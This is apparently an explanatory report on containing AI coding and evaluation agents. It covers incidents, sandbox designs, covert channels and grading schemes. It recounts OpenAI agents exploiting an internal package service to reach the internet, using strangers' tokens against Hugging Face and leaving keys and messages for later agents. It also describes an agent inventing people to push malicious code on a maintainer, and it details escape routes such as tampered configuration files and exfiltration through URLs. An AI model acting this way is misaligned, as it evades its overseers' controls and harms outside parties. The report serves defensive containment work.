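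OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the test's solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR read the agents' reasoning closely, but to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR did not check OpenAI's report or repairs, so the account of how Artifactory failed comes mostly from OpenAI. However, OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, validated its key findings and that JFrog helped to reproduce the flaws.

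Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access at about that time. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents and their use of Artifactory, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

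The incident is much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try this. These agents probably looked for a way out because some of their tasks were impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reports, from its own preliminary experiments, that its production instructions and software can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These figures concern how hard an agent tries to get out, but the flaws in Artifactory would have been there for any client, including one that had been tricked by a planted instruction.

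### From the open internet to a short list

Some sandboxes allow full internet access by design. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed it in a test it reported in August 2026, because its agents needed to download tools. The agents were solving challenges on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and AISI had switched off the model developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but writes that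 in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but that isn't a reliable rate for the model. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed.

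No agent in these runs tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems. The limits had never forbidden internet access, so there was no escape by the usual definition, and a test that counted only escapes would have given this sandbox a perfect score. AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, but the activity had started three days earlier.

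METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a much tighter arrangement in Hawk, the platform on which METR runs its evaluations. A sandbox in Hawk has no internet access unless someone grants it. Under the strict setting, whoever configures the evaluation lists the exact hosts that are permitted, and a task can't add to the list. Hawk can then run a separate proxy for each attempt at a task, outside the sandbox, that accepts only requests to fetch data. An agent can copy a GitHub repository, for instance, but can't send changes to it. The proxy also blocks connections to private addresses, so an agent can't use a permitted hostname to reach other machines on the internal network.

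METR admits that this still lets some data out, because the agent can write a secret into the address of a page it requests. An attacker who plants an instruction to do this would also have to see the requests that reach the permitted host, which is unlikely for a big package registry but quite likely for a small website on the list. Hawk's documentation only describes a design, so it can't show how well the proxy would hold up against a thousand cooperating agents. The design would have removed one thing those agents relied on, because attempts at different tasks don't share a proxy.

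A read-only rule also prevents the developer's agent from delivering the fix. Something outside the sandbox has to deliver it with her token.

### A token the agent never holds

Putting a token in an environment variable is a weak way to give an agent access, because any program the agent starts can normally read it, including the installation script of a package written by a stranger. In Red Hat's test, a single request was enough to steal everything stored this way.

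OpenAI had given many of its research containers the same Artifactory credential. The credential allowed agents to write files, so in May they could use it to leave each other messages without exploiting a flaw. In June, a flaw in Artifactory let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's credential. When sandboxes share a credential, the service can't limit or revoke one sandbox's access without affecting the others. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but by then the agents had learned a lot about the service.

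Stolen credentials can also keep working after the run in which an agent took them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Containing an agent therefore requires revoking every credential it could have copied, as well as stopping it.

In the strong arrangement, a broker outside the sandbox holds the credential. Hawk does this for access to the language model. A trusted program called the runner makes every call to the model, and the sandbox, where the agent's commands run, has neither a key nor the address of the gateway that carries the calls. The runner uses a short-lived login instead of the provider's key, and Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration contains a provider's key.

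For the bug fix, the agent would hand its changes to a broker on the laptop. The broker would check that they are going to the right branch of the right repository, add the token and send them on. An attacker who had taken over the agent could still push a bad change to that branch, but couldn't copy the token and use it later from another computer. Nor could the attacker delete other branches, as an agent at Anthropic did by mistake.

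A broker is also a service that the sandbox may contact, so the rule about reach applies to it. A flaw in the broker might let an agent use every credential the broker holds. A broker that held all the developer's tokens, with no limit on time or purpose, could be a worse risk than a single narrow token in the sandbox. The principle of least privilege therefore applies to the broker too. In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, a co-founder of the security company Pillar, also calls for separate authorisation of serious actions. For example, an agent that reconciles invoices could propose corrections but couldn't change a supplier's bank details without approval.

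Credential brokers protect only the credentials that people entrust to them. The tokens OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face belonged to strangers who had exposed them by accident, and one public dataset contained 14. Preventing this requires limiting where the agent can connect, because protecting the developer's own token doesn't stop the agent from using other people's.

### Files that other programs trust

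Most sandboxes for coding agents let the agent write freely in the project folder. This can be unsafe even though the folder contains only the project the developer wants changed, because other programs on her laptop read the same folder with her full permissions. An editor may load settings from it, look there for the right version of Python, or automatically run a command specified in the project.

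*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel of Pillar, 2026) describes seven ways to escape the sandboxes of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote a file where it was allowed to, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or took instructions from it.

The other three have different causes. One sandbox allowed everything except a list of known dangers, and the list omitted something dangerous. In another case, a tool approved a command because its name looked harmless, without checking what it would do with the options the agent had chosen. The last, which affected three of the four tools, involved Docker's background service. This service runs on the laptop with high privileges, and an agent that can contact it can ask it to do things the sandbox would have refused.

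Pillar has reason to stress the danger because it sells a product that watches for this kind of handover, but the vendors' responses give its findings some support. The researchers list the flaws in Cursor and Codex as fixed, and OpenAI paid them a reward for one. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

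Google reasons that a developer would first have to trust a repository containing planted instructions. Developers routinely work with other people's repositories, so this requirement offers little protection against an outside attacker. It offers none against an agent that is itself trying to escape, because such an agent can write the file without planted instructions. Human researchers worked out the seven cases over several months, so the cases don't show how often a model would think of doing this.

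The repository itself can also be dangerous. Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, reports research at Datadog, another company that sells security products, in which a project's own configuration could influence Codex before the user typed anything.

A microVM helps only while the files stay inside it. If the developer shares the project folder with the microVM, her editor on the laptop will read whatever the agent writes there. Sharing the whole folder and forbidding the agent to touch a few named files is weak protection. In one of the Cursor cases, rules like this failed because the files that mattered could be in places the rules didn't cover.

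Running the helper programs under the same limits as the agent is safer, and Cohen and colleagues recommend it where possible. The editor's extensions, the project's automatic commands and the tests would then all run inside the microVM, so a file that the agent had tampered with would give the agent no new access. The developer would take out only the changes to the source code, as a readable list of edits. Cohen and colleagues would also require explicit approval whenever an agent changes something that starts automatically, and would keep a record of which files the agent wrote. As with any permission prompt, the developer may approve without reading, though a rare prompt about an unusual file is more likely to get her attention than the fortieth prompt of the day.

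The agents also broke into Hugging Face through this kind of exit. Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, and the agents uploaded some that made the servers disclose credentials and later run commands. Inside OpenAI, an agent also replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's storage with its own, so that another system might start it. OpenAI found no evidence that any system did.

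Karliner (2026), in *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples*, calls the OpenAI incident the eighth in the series, because trusted software outside the sandbox again acted on the agent's behalf. The incidents are similar in that respect, but they need different repairs. JFrog could patch the programming errors in Artifactory, whereas an editor that runs a project's automatic commands is working as intended, and the mistake is letting a confined agent write those commands. Karliner also classes the incident as a case of an incomplete blocklist, but OpenAI's network rule was closer to a short allowlist, and it failed because of what one permitted entry could reach.

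### Tools on the provider's servers

Some of an agent's tools run outside the sandbox, because several model providers offer web search, page fetching and code execution on their own servers. When the model requests a search, the provider runs it and returns the result over the same connection as the model's replies. The sandbox has to allow that connection for any agent that uses a remote model. Red Hat's strict filter would have let such a search through if the model's server had offered one.

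The model's server is on the allowlist, but it can also give the agent a way to reach sites outside the sandbox. This arrangement is weak if the provider's tool can fetch live pages from any address while the developer's private code is in the conversation. A planted instruction could get the model to put some of that code into a web address on the attacker's site and have the tool fetch it. The developer's own filter could detect only an encrypted connection to the provider.

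A careful design can have the same gap. In Hawk, the trusted runner calls the model and has open internet access. If an evaluation offered the agent a search tool that ran on the provider's servers, the sandbox's strict rules wouldn't apply to what that tool fetched.

The simplest strong option is to switch these tools off for work that involves secrets. If the agent needs the web, the developer can run a search tool inside the sandbox, so that its traffic goes through her own proxy and is subject to her allowlist. Alternatively, the provider can answer from stored copies of pages, so that the agent can't send data to a site through a new request.

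There is less public evidence about this exit than about the others. The nearest case involves WebCache, a service outside OpenAI's research containers that OpenAI provided to fetch web content for agents under central controls. On 26 May, agents in a separate piece of research used it to publish content. With tokens they had found on the web, they created a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a small program there that relayed further requests for them.

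This shows that a fetching tool needs limits on what it can send, wherever it runs. WebCache served OpenAI's own research, so this doesn't show that the search tools in OpenAI's products have the same weakness. After the July incident, OpenAI cut the private links between the containers and WebCache. High-risk workloads may now use only a cached service for particular purposes, and other workloads need case-by-case approval to access live pages.

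When code runs on the provider's servers, a malicious package there can't read the keys on the developer's laptop. But she then depends on a sandbox she can't inspect, and it contains the source code she uploaded. METR similarly warns its users that Hawk's network guarantees don't extend to outside sandbox services, and that they should verify the isolation of those services before relying on it.

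## What is the strongest containment that can be built today?

The developer left each exit open because the job needed it, so a job that needs less can have tighter limits, even on the same hardware. If every package the project uses is already installed, the agent can fix the bug without network access. If the fix might require a library the agent hasn't found yet, some path to a registry has to stay open, and data can leave by that path.

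She can often run the job offline by downloading the packages beforehand and building them into the sandbox's starting image. A malicious package could still get in this way, but it could not send out any data it collected.

### Closing the exits one at a time

Suppose a user starts by running the agent as an ordinary process on her laptop, then adds limits until the agent can no longer do its work. Moving the agent into a microVM gives it a separate kernel. This closes the most direct route to the laptop, so an attacker has to rely on flaws in the hypervisor or the virtual devices. The user mostly loses speed and direct use of the graphics processor.

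Running the agent without root inside the microVM makes those remaining flaws harder to exploit. Januscape and the 2026 flaws in Firecracker and Kata's file sharing all required root in the guest, so an agent without it would first have to break the guest kernel. But an agent without root can't install system software or change most settings, and many projects assume it can.

Removing a microVM's virtual network card blocks network access more firmly than a firewall rule does, because root inside the microVM can't turn on a device that isn't there. Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, does this for some of its sandboxes. The agent then can't install anything from the internet or test anything against an outside service. A smaller side effect, which METR warns about, is that the sandbox's clock drifts.

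A microVM with no network card still has one channel to the outside, because software outside the sandbox has to send in the agent's commands and collect the results. In Hawk, that software is Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, also from UK AISI, lists a future risk that sandboxed agents will use this channel to attack Inspect's code. The risk matters in Hawk because the runner, the program that contains Inspect, has open internet access. METR also acknowledges that an attacker who took control of the runner could change its network rules.

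Keeping secrets out of the sandbox reduces what an agent can leak, though it doesn't close any route out. A credential broker can hold the repository token outside the sandbox. The source code has to stay inside because the agent must read it to repair it, and a bug that appears only with real customer records is hard to fix without those records.

If the disk is destroyed when a job ends, an agent can't use it to leave an altered start-up file or a message for the next agent. Hawk creates a new disk for each attempt at a task and destroys it afterwards. Starting afresh is also quick. AWS offers Firecracker microVMs for agent sessions that start from a saved snapshot in under a second, though each can run for at most eight hours. But the agent loses its notes and half-finished builds unless somebody exports them.

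This setup still runs on the developer's laptop, so an agent that escaped through a flaw in the hypervisor would be on the same machine as her login keys. If the microVM ran on a separate computer that held nothing else, an escaped agent would find no keys or other data there. Dedicated hardware also means that no other workloads share the machine, so the agent can't spy on them through a side channel. The agent can still do almost all the same work, but an organisation with thousands of agents can't easily buy a computer for each, and Hawk's sandboxes normally share machines.

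Unplugging that computer from every network and removing its wireless hardware, which engineers call an air gap, prevents an agent from escaping remotely through an unknown flaw in a proxy or firewall. If Artifactory had been behind an air gap with OpenAI's agents, they could not have reached Hugging Face through it, whatever flaws they found. But a model that runs on a provider's servers needs a connection, so the developer would have to run a model on her own hardware, and most companies don't release their best models. A company testing its own model doesn't have this problem. Security patches also stop arriving automatically, so a disconnected hypervisor can stay vulnerable long after a fix exists.

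Someone still has to copy the fix off the machine. A memory stick carried back and forth acts as a slow network, and it can carry an infected file as easily as a useful one. A data diode is hardware that passes data in only one direction, for instance an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the developer loads the bug report and the code before the run and allows only outbound data afterwards, nobody outside can steer the agent while it works.

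A checker on the receiving side could then accept a single text file of edits below a size limit and reject changes to anything that runs automatically. A guide from AI Engineer gives a similar example where one selected artifact may leave the sandbox and the operator keeps an export record as evidence. This design rules out back-and-forth during a run, so the agent needs a new run to see how its fix does on the team's test server or to answer a reviewer's question.

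### What METR runs in practice

Hawk, a system for running large numbers of evaluations, combines many of these controls but has no air gap. It has two isolation levels.

| Control | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary around the kernel | usually none, an ordinary container | gVisor or a microVM |
| Who decides on internet access | the task | whoever configures the evaluation |
| Powers of the root account | the container's default set | six, such as changing user or overriding file permissions |
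| Programs may gain new privileges | yes | no |
| Agent may be root | yes | yes, unless the evaluation forbids it |
| System files writable | yes | yes, unless the evaluation forbids it |

The strict level can use three runtimes. gVisor is usually the default. An operator can instead choose Nitro, which gives each part of the sandbox a microVM on AWS's Nitro hypervisor. An evaluation can also specify Kata, which METR has hardened with a signed guest kernel and a proxy outside the microVM. The last two rows of the table are optional because most tasks aren't built for them. For example, an image built to run as root doesn't start without root access.

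A sandbox can be weaker than its label if a server lacks the right software and falls back to a plain container. At its strict level, Hawk won't start the sandbox in that case, and it rejects any task that requests internet access the evaluation hasn't granted. At both levels, Hawk rejects any sandbox setting that nobody has reviewed, including those added by a software upgrade.

This is a good rule, though it only ensures that the controls are in place. METR states that Hawk doesn't yet test a sandbox for escapes before a sensitive run. The label "strict" also covers boundaries of different strength. On a system that normally uses Nitro, a sandbox with a shared storage volume runs on gVisor instead, and Hawk logs the reason. A comparison of two strict runs therefore needs to account for which runtime each used.

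The largest exception is for tasks that need graphics processors, which the hardened runtimes don't support. Hawk refuses these tasks unless the evaluation explicitly allows the exception. The part of the sandbox that uses the graphics processor then runs as an ordinary container, where root's six powers apply to the real machine's kernel. The network limits still apply, and the other parts of the sandbox keep their stronger boundary. METR advises compensating by removing internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using dedicated machines. Agents that train or study AI models usually need graphics processors, so some of the agents that most need strong containment may get the weakest kernel boundary that the strict level permits.

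Search tools that run on the model provider's servers are another exception. An operator can make Hawk's gateway reject requests for them, but only for strict evaluations that use restricted credentials. The error message doesn't name the setting that would allow the tools, because the model being tested may read it.

### What the strict controls cost

The drawback that METR has measured most closely is how slowly programs start under Kata's tighter network settings. It measured 35 starts a second on half a processor core. At that rate, a build that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would spend nearly five minutes on the starts alone, compared with about 25 seconds on the open setting. The slowdown is smaller for parallel work. Eight loops running at once reached a combined 190 or so starts a second, compared with 360 on the open setting, and with 64 loops the difference disappeared.

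Kata sandboxes also have a traffic limit. The system records every byte that crosses the microVM's boundary, including command output, and shuts the microVM down after a lifetime total of about 8 GiB. METR therefore tells users to build large datasets into the image, which also makes offline jobs possible.

In a Nitro sandbox, memory and processor time are fixed at the start, and the disk is 10 GiB unless the task asks for another size. Programs that create their own sandbox, such as the Chromium browser in its normal mode, fail. METR suggests running those tasks on gVisor, so the task's requirements again lead to weaker containment. According to METR's documentation, most tasks run unchanged at the strict level, which suggests that many people who use weaker settings could strengthen their containment with little effort.

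### Moving the guard out of reach

An agent that took over the host's kernel could change Hawk's rules and read the proxy's credentials. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft that is meant to contain the agent even then. It runs the agent and the program that enforces its limits in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host's operating system.

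The agent's machine has two devices for communication, one for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the guard's machine. The guard checks each request against the policy, adds a credential if the request is allowed, and writes a log. It also sends its records to an outside ledger that nobody can rewrite, and a new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger. The design assumes that the agent already controls its own kernel and that the host may be helping it.

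The overall slowdown looks modest. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the ledger. Local work took 28% longer per step, but waiting for the model made up over 70% of the total time. Large transfers between the two machines slowed much more, with throughput 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in one machine.

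Airlock is still a prototype, and no commercial processor with the necessary Arm feature was available. The performance tests ran on a small development board that imitates the feature in software, so they can't measure how well the hardware boundary would hold. The guard's machine also runs a full Linux kernel, which nobody has verified. But the agent can attack the guard only through two devices, instead of through everything a host normally exposes. Airlock doesn't guarantee protection against misuse of permitted remote services, so an agent could still escape through a vulnerable package service on the allowlist.

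### What a mathematical proof adds

The seL4 kernel comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. Its verified code is about 10,000 lines long. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only the few things that need full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves files and most device drivers to ordinary programs.

Its developers used formal verification. They wrote an exact mathematical description of what the kernel should do, then proved that the code matches it in every possible state, whereas testing can try only some. A computer program checked each step of the proof. According to seL4, the C code of every verified version does what the description says and nothing more. For some versions, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so an error by the compiler (the program that translates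 C into machine code) would be detected.

Other proofs show that the description itself keeps programs apart. A program can't change another's data without authorisation, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets. The secrecy property needs a precise definition, and researchers use one called noninterference. Write s ~ t when an observer can't tell two states of the machine, s and t, apart. A system has the property if, for every such pair,

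s ~ t implies step(s) ~ step(t),

where step(s) is the state after the system's next action. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates a violation with two machines, each with one public and one private value. The public values match and the private ones differ, so an observer sees no difference. If a program now sets the public value to 1 depending on the private one, the public values differ, and the observer can work out the secret.

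Every such proof depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out. The hardware must work as documented. About 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, must be correct. Devices that can write to memory directly must be absent or work correctly. The secrecy proof covers stored data inside the kernel but not timing, so a program might still get secret information by measuring how long an operation takes.

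The kernel's record supports the method. The project reports no failure of functional correctness in the verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. It has found defects in versions without a proof, including those for multicore systems and for hardware virtualization on x86 processors. It has also found small defects in the unproved parts of verified versions. This is the project's own account, but people have used and tested the kernel throughout that time.

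But those gaps affect code that a coding agent would rely on. The agent's tools are built for Linux, so Linux would have to run in a virtual machine on seL4. On most laptops, that would use the virtualization code in which the project has found defects. The program that imitates a disk for the virtual machine would also need checking. According to NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the kernel originated, the secrecy proof also assumes that devices do not access memory directly or send interrupts. An ordinary laptop relies on its disk and network devices doing both.

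Amazon has applied the same method to a commercial cloud. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component that controls access to the memory of virtual machines, and the rest of the hypervisor must go through it for any operation that touches a customer's data. It does the job that KVM, which contained the Januscape flaw, does on Linux. The models and proofs total 330,000 lines.

It is less clear exactly what the proof covers. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a proof that all operations behave correctly. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) later described a narrower proof, which covers the calls for starting, running and removing a virtual machine and assumes, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, but until they do, customers have to rely on Amazon's own claims. The engine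 runs on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, so the proof doesn't cover Nitro sandboxes on older or Intel-type servers.

Verification can also apply to the checker, the program that decides what an agent may do. *Containment Verification* (2026) models the AI as code whose body is left empty, so it could request any action. A proof that the checker never allows a forbidden action then holds for every model, however capable or hostile. The proof covers only actions that go through the checker. The sandbox, kernel and hardware underneath are audited rather than proved correct. Nobody has yet combined such proofs into one that covers everything from an agent's request down to the processor.

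### Signals through shared hardware

Even a correct kernel can leak information. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described how a confined program could signal to a cooperating program on the same computer by varying the load it put on the machine. The second program reads the message by measuring how much its own work slows down. Lampson called this a covert channel, because nobody intended system load to carry information.

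Confidential virtual machines have the same problem. In Airlock, the agent's machine still contacts the host when it reads certain device settings, and Abdollahi and colleagues note that an agent working with a hostile host could encode data in the timing of those contacts. Shared processor caches provide other channels. Designers can add noise or separate programs further, but any two programs that share a resource can still affect each other slightly.

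How much a covert channel matters depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, while ten megabytes of source code would take about two and a half years. Some covert channels are far faster, but since even a slow one can leak a key in minutes, keeping keys out of the sandbox is a better defence than trying to close every channel. The agent also needs a receiver for the signal, and it is unlikely to have one on a dedicated, air-gapped computer unless an attacker can get near the machine or has already planted something on it.

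Flaws in the hypervisor and the processor are harder to bound, since nobody knows how many remain. The proofs for seL4 and Nitro assume correct hardware, and Airlock also excludes physical attacks. Dedicated hardware and an air gap leave these flaws in place but limit what an agent gains by exploiting one, because the agent would control a computer with no secrets and no network connection.

### The person who merges the fix

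Even in the tightest of these arrangements, the developer ends up running the agent's edits in her company's web application. METR writes that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", and recommends human approval of an agent's actions for high-risk runs. An agent could deliberately cause harm outside the sandbox by putting a subtle security hole in the fix for her to install. The agent in AISI's test invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting its code, but this agent wouldn't need to, because the developer asked for the fix.

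A checker at the exit can confirm that the file is small, readable and limited to the right parts of the project, but it can't rule out deliberately hidden flaws in the code. Review by a colleague or another model helps, though how much is unknown. The repaired application can also run in its own sandbox to limit what a hidden flaw gives access to.

Containment is strongest when the agent's task needs only a small answer. If the agent only has to say whether a program contains a known bug, the checker can let out a single yes or no. The agent could still lie, but it couldn't send out a key or working code. A bug fix needs at least a few lines, and a whole application needs thousands, which no reviewer will read with equal care. However good the hardware is, the strongest achievable containment weakens as the useful output grows.

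### A ceiling with a date

The strongest containment available therefore leaves some risk, and the estimate of that risk changes. Processors with Arm's confidential computing feature would let engineers test Airlock's boundary on real hardware, and Amazon intends to extend its proofs to more of the Isolation Engine. Both steps would lower the estimate. A newly discovered flaw raises it immediately, as Januscape did for microVMs on Linux, and so does an agent that is better at finding flaws than the sandbox's builders.

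## How can sandboxes be graded against a common standard?

Few developers can inspect a hypervisor's filters, trace what every permitted service can reach, and read two years of vulnerability records before they choose a sandbox. With a common standard, someone else could do that work once and publish a grade. The grade could be based on the sandbox's mechanisms, test results, or the quality of the evidence for its maker's claims.

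Mechanisms are the easiest to check. Under Hawk's strict level, a sandbox starts only if it has the required controls, and METR's *hardening high risk evals* lists the settings that permit an exception. But a mechanism can be present and do little. A firewall may enforce its allowlist and still let an agent reach the internet through an allowed service, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory.

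Tests get closer to what a buyer wants to know. AISI built SandboxEscapeBench for this purpose and keeps some of its challenges private. But a test result depends on who tried to escape and how hard they tried, and testers can misread what they see. In early runs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov classed arrakis as having no system-call filter by default because they checked only its main thread, but the other 32 threads had a filter.

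An evidence grade records how we know whether a sandbox works. Two identical microVMs could deserve different grades if one maker has published its code and tests and the other has published only a blog post. Good evidence can also show that a sandbox is weak, as it would for a thoroughly studied container with an open network.

### What the Orange Book graded

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, sorted operating systems into seven classes, from D (lowest) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (highest). A C2 system had to hold each user accountable through logins and audit records. A B1 system had to put security labels on data and enforce them. At B2 the developer also had to search for covert channels, and at B3 the part of the system that enforced the rules had to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

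A1 required the same security features as B3 but more assurance, meaning stronger grounds for believing that the features work. For A1, the developer had to write a formal specification of the design and check it against a mathematical model of the security policy. The modern equivalent would be two microVMs with the same devices and filters, where only one has a proof that its design satisfies the security policy.

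The Orange Book graded features and assurance on a single scale, so a company with no classified documents couldn't get a B-level grade without adding labels it had no use for. The Common Criteria, an international standard since 1999 (ISO/IEC 15408), separated the two. A document called a protection profile sets out the threats and required features for a class of products. A separate scale, from EAL1 (basic testing) to EAL7 (a formally verified design), grades how thoroughly an evaluator has examined a product.

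An assurance level therefore means little without the profile. Windows 2000 received EAL4 certification in 2002, which required a methodical review of its design. But the profile used for the evaluation assumed that users were not hostile and required protection only against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. A sandbox could earn a similar certificate for containing accidents, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about how well the sandbox contains an agent that looks for a way out.

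A certificate also covers only one version in one configuration, so it can quickly go out of date when a product changes every few weeks. Other products keep using old engines after fixes are available. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of isolation engines usually release a fix on the day a coordinated disclosure becomes public, but products built on those engines can take far longer to adopt it. In May 2026, arrakis was still using a version of Cloud Hypervisor it had adopted in February 2025. Self-hosted e2b defaulted to a Firecracker version that was 399 days old, although another of the project's registries had newer builds. A grade for Firecracker would be weak evidence about a product that ships last year's version, so any grade for a sandbox needs to include the engine's version and a date.

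### Three axes at UK AISI

UK AISI published a sandboxing protocol in August 2025, together with its Inspect toolkit. The protocol grades isolation on three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code. The host axis covers how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or compromising it. The network axis covers the model's contact with outside systems, including the internet.

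Separate grades let a team accept a weaker limit in one area when a limit in another is strict. If the bug-fixing agent may only read files and propose edits, it can't run an exploit against the kernel, so a modest host boundary may be enough. Separate grades also make a weak boundary visible when another is strong. In AISI's own cyber-range tests, no agent attacked the host boundary, and there was no network boundary. A single overall grade would have combined the two into a middling score that didn't show the network boundary was missing.

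The protocol is flexible because AISI had several threats in mind. In 2025 it was mainly concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident. It was also running more tests that deliberately ask an agent to escape, and researching defences against misaligned models that might attack their sandboxes. The toolkit has separate plugins for ordinary Docker containers, larger container environments and full virtual machines, and AISI intends the virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. A senior official and a technical lead choose the isolation for each evaluation. AISI's later Engineering Playbook takes the same approach, and AISI describes its isolation layer as "matching containment to the risk of the work". The protocol therefore helps evaluators decide how much isolation a job needs, but it doesn't certify that a product provides it.

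The published announcement names the axes but doesn't define their levels, which have short codes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite one combination, T0.H2.N2, for the single operator in their study. The 0 for tooling presumably means no restriction on tools, since their study concerns arbitrary Python. They use the code to name a threat model, whereas AISI describes the axes as classifying isolation. The two are easy to confuse, but a reader can't infer from the strength of a boundary which attacker it has to hold against.

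### NVIDIA's two tiers

NVIDIA's guidance works more like a building code. Its red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists three mandatory controls and six recommended ones. The mandatory controls are:

- limits on egress, so that the agent can't contact arbitrary sites
- a block on writing files outside the project folder
- a block on writing to configuration files anywhere, including inside the project folder

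The recommended controls include blocking reads outside the project folder, keeping secrets out of the agent's environment, regularly clearing out the sandbox and running the whole editor inside it. Using virtualization to give the sandbox its own kernel is also only recommended, which may seem odd given how much of the host's kernel a container exposes.

NVIDIA's threat model, which focuses mainly on prompt injection, explains this. The attacker usually wants to copy the developer's keys or open a remote connection to her laptop, and neither requires an exploit if the network is open. Altering a start-up file is almost as easy. Attacking the kernel is much harder because it requires a working exploit for that kernel. NVIDIA mandates the controls that stop the easy attacks it has seen in practice. The guidance doesn't cover harm from an agent's inaccurate output, which NVIDIA considers the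 user's responsibility.

This ordering might change if the agent is trying to escape, because it may be able to write the exploit itself. The OpenAI incident suggests that egress would remain a priority, since the block on direct connections held even against an agent with root on the virtual machine. The mandatory tier looks weak at restricting what the agent can read. A sandbox with only the three mandatory controls lets the agent read the developer's login keys, so one mistake in the allowlist is enough to leak them.

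NVIDIA also says that an exception approved for one network connection shouldn't carry over to the next. This matters for grading because products with the same controls can differ a good deal in how easily a tired user can switch them off.

### Seven layers, scored from 0 to 4

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to put sandbox products on one scale. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation (what separates the agent from the host), resource limits, the file system, the network, credentials, action governance and observability. Action governance means controlling what the agent does with the access it has, for example with a rule against deleting production systems. Observability means keeping records of what the agent did.

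Each layer gets a strength score.

| Strength | Meaning | Example for the network | Example for compute isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no enforcement | open internet | an ordinary process |
| 1 | the program can get round the limit | a proxy setting that programs may ignore | none listed |
| 2 | separate software enforces it, and the operator can change it | a proxy that all web traffic must pass through | a container |
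| 3 | the kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | a kernel filter on addresses | gVisor, or a process under Landlock or Seatbelt |
| 4 | the protected thing is absent, or hardware keeps it apart | no network device | a microVM |

A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how fine-grained the control is. A switch that turns the network on or off gets 1, a list of permitted addresses gets 2, and a rule that allows downloads but blocks uploads gets 3. In the taxonomy, a product's "fingerprint" is its seven strength scores written in order, such as 4/4/4/0/2/-/2, where a dash marks a layer that the product doesn't address.

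The taxonomy uses fixed rules to turn the scores into verdicts on seven threats, including data theft, destructive operations and escape. Data theft counts as addressed if the file system, network and credential layers all score at least 2, and as partially addressed if only one or two do.

The taxonomy deliberately covers only an agent's harmful actions, not whether a mistake, a planted instruction or a scheming model caused them. This makes the taxonomy broad, but a pass mark of 2 gives much more assurance against a mistaken upload than against an agent that searches the proxy for flaws.

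The scale is also coarse at the top. Arrakis, e2b and microsandbox all get 4 for compute isolation because they are microVMs, although microsandbox puts no filter on its host-side process and arrakis gives the agent a working KVM device. An up-to-date engine scores the same as one from last year. Short-lived tokens get 4 for credentials, the same as a broker outside the sandbox, even though an agent can read and use such a token until it expires. The network score doesn't depend on what a permitted destination can reach, so a kernel filter with one dangerous entry on its allowlist still gets 3.

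| Scheme | Danger mainly in view | What it grades | Egress limits | A separate kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
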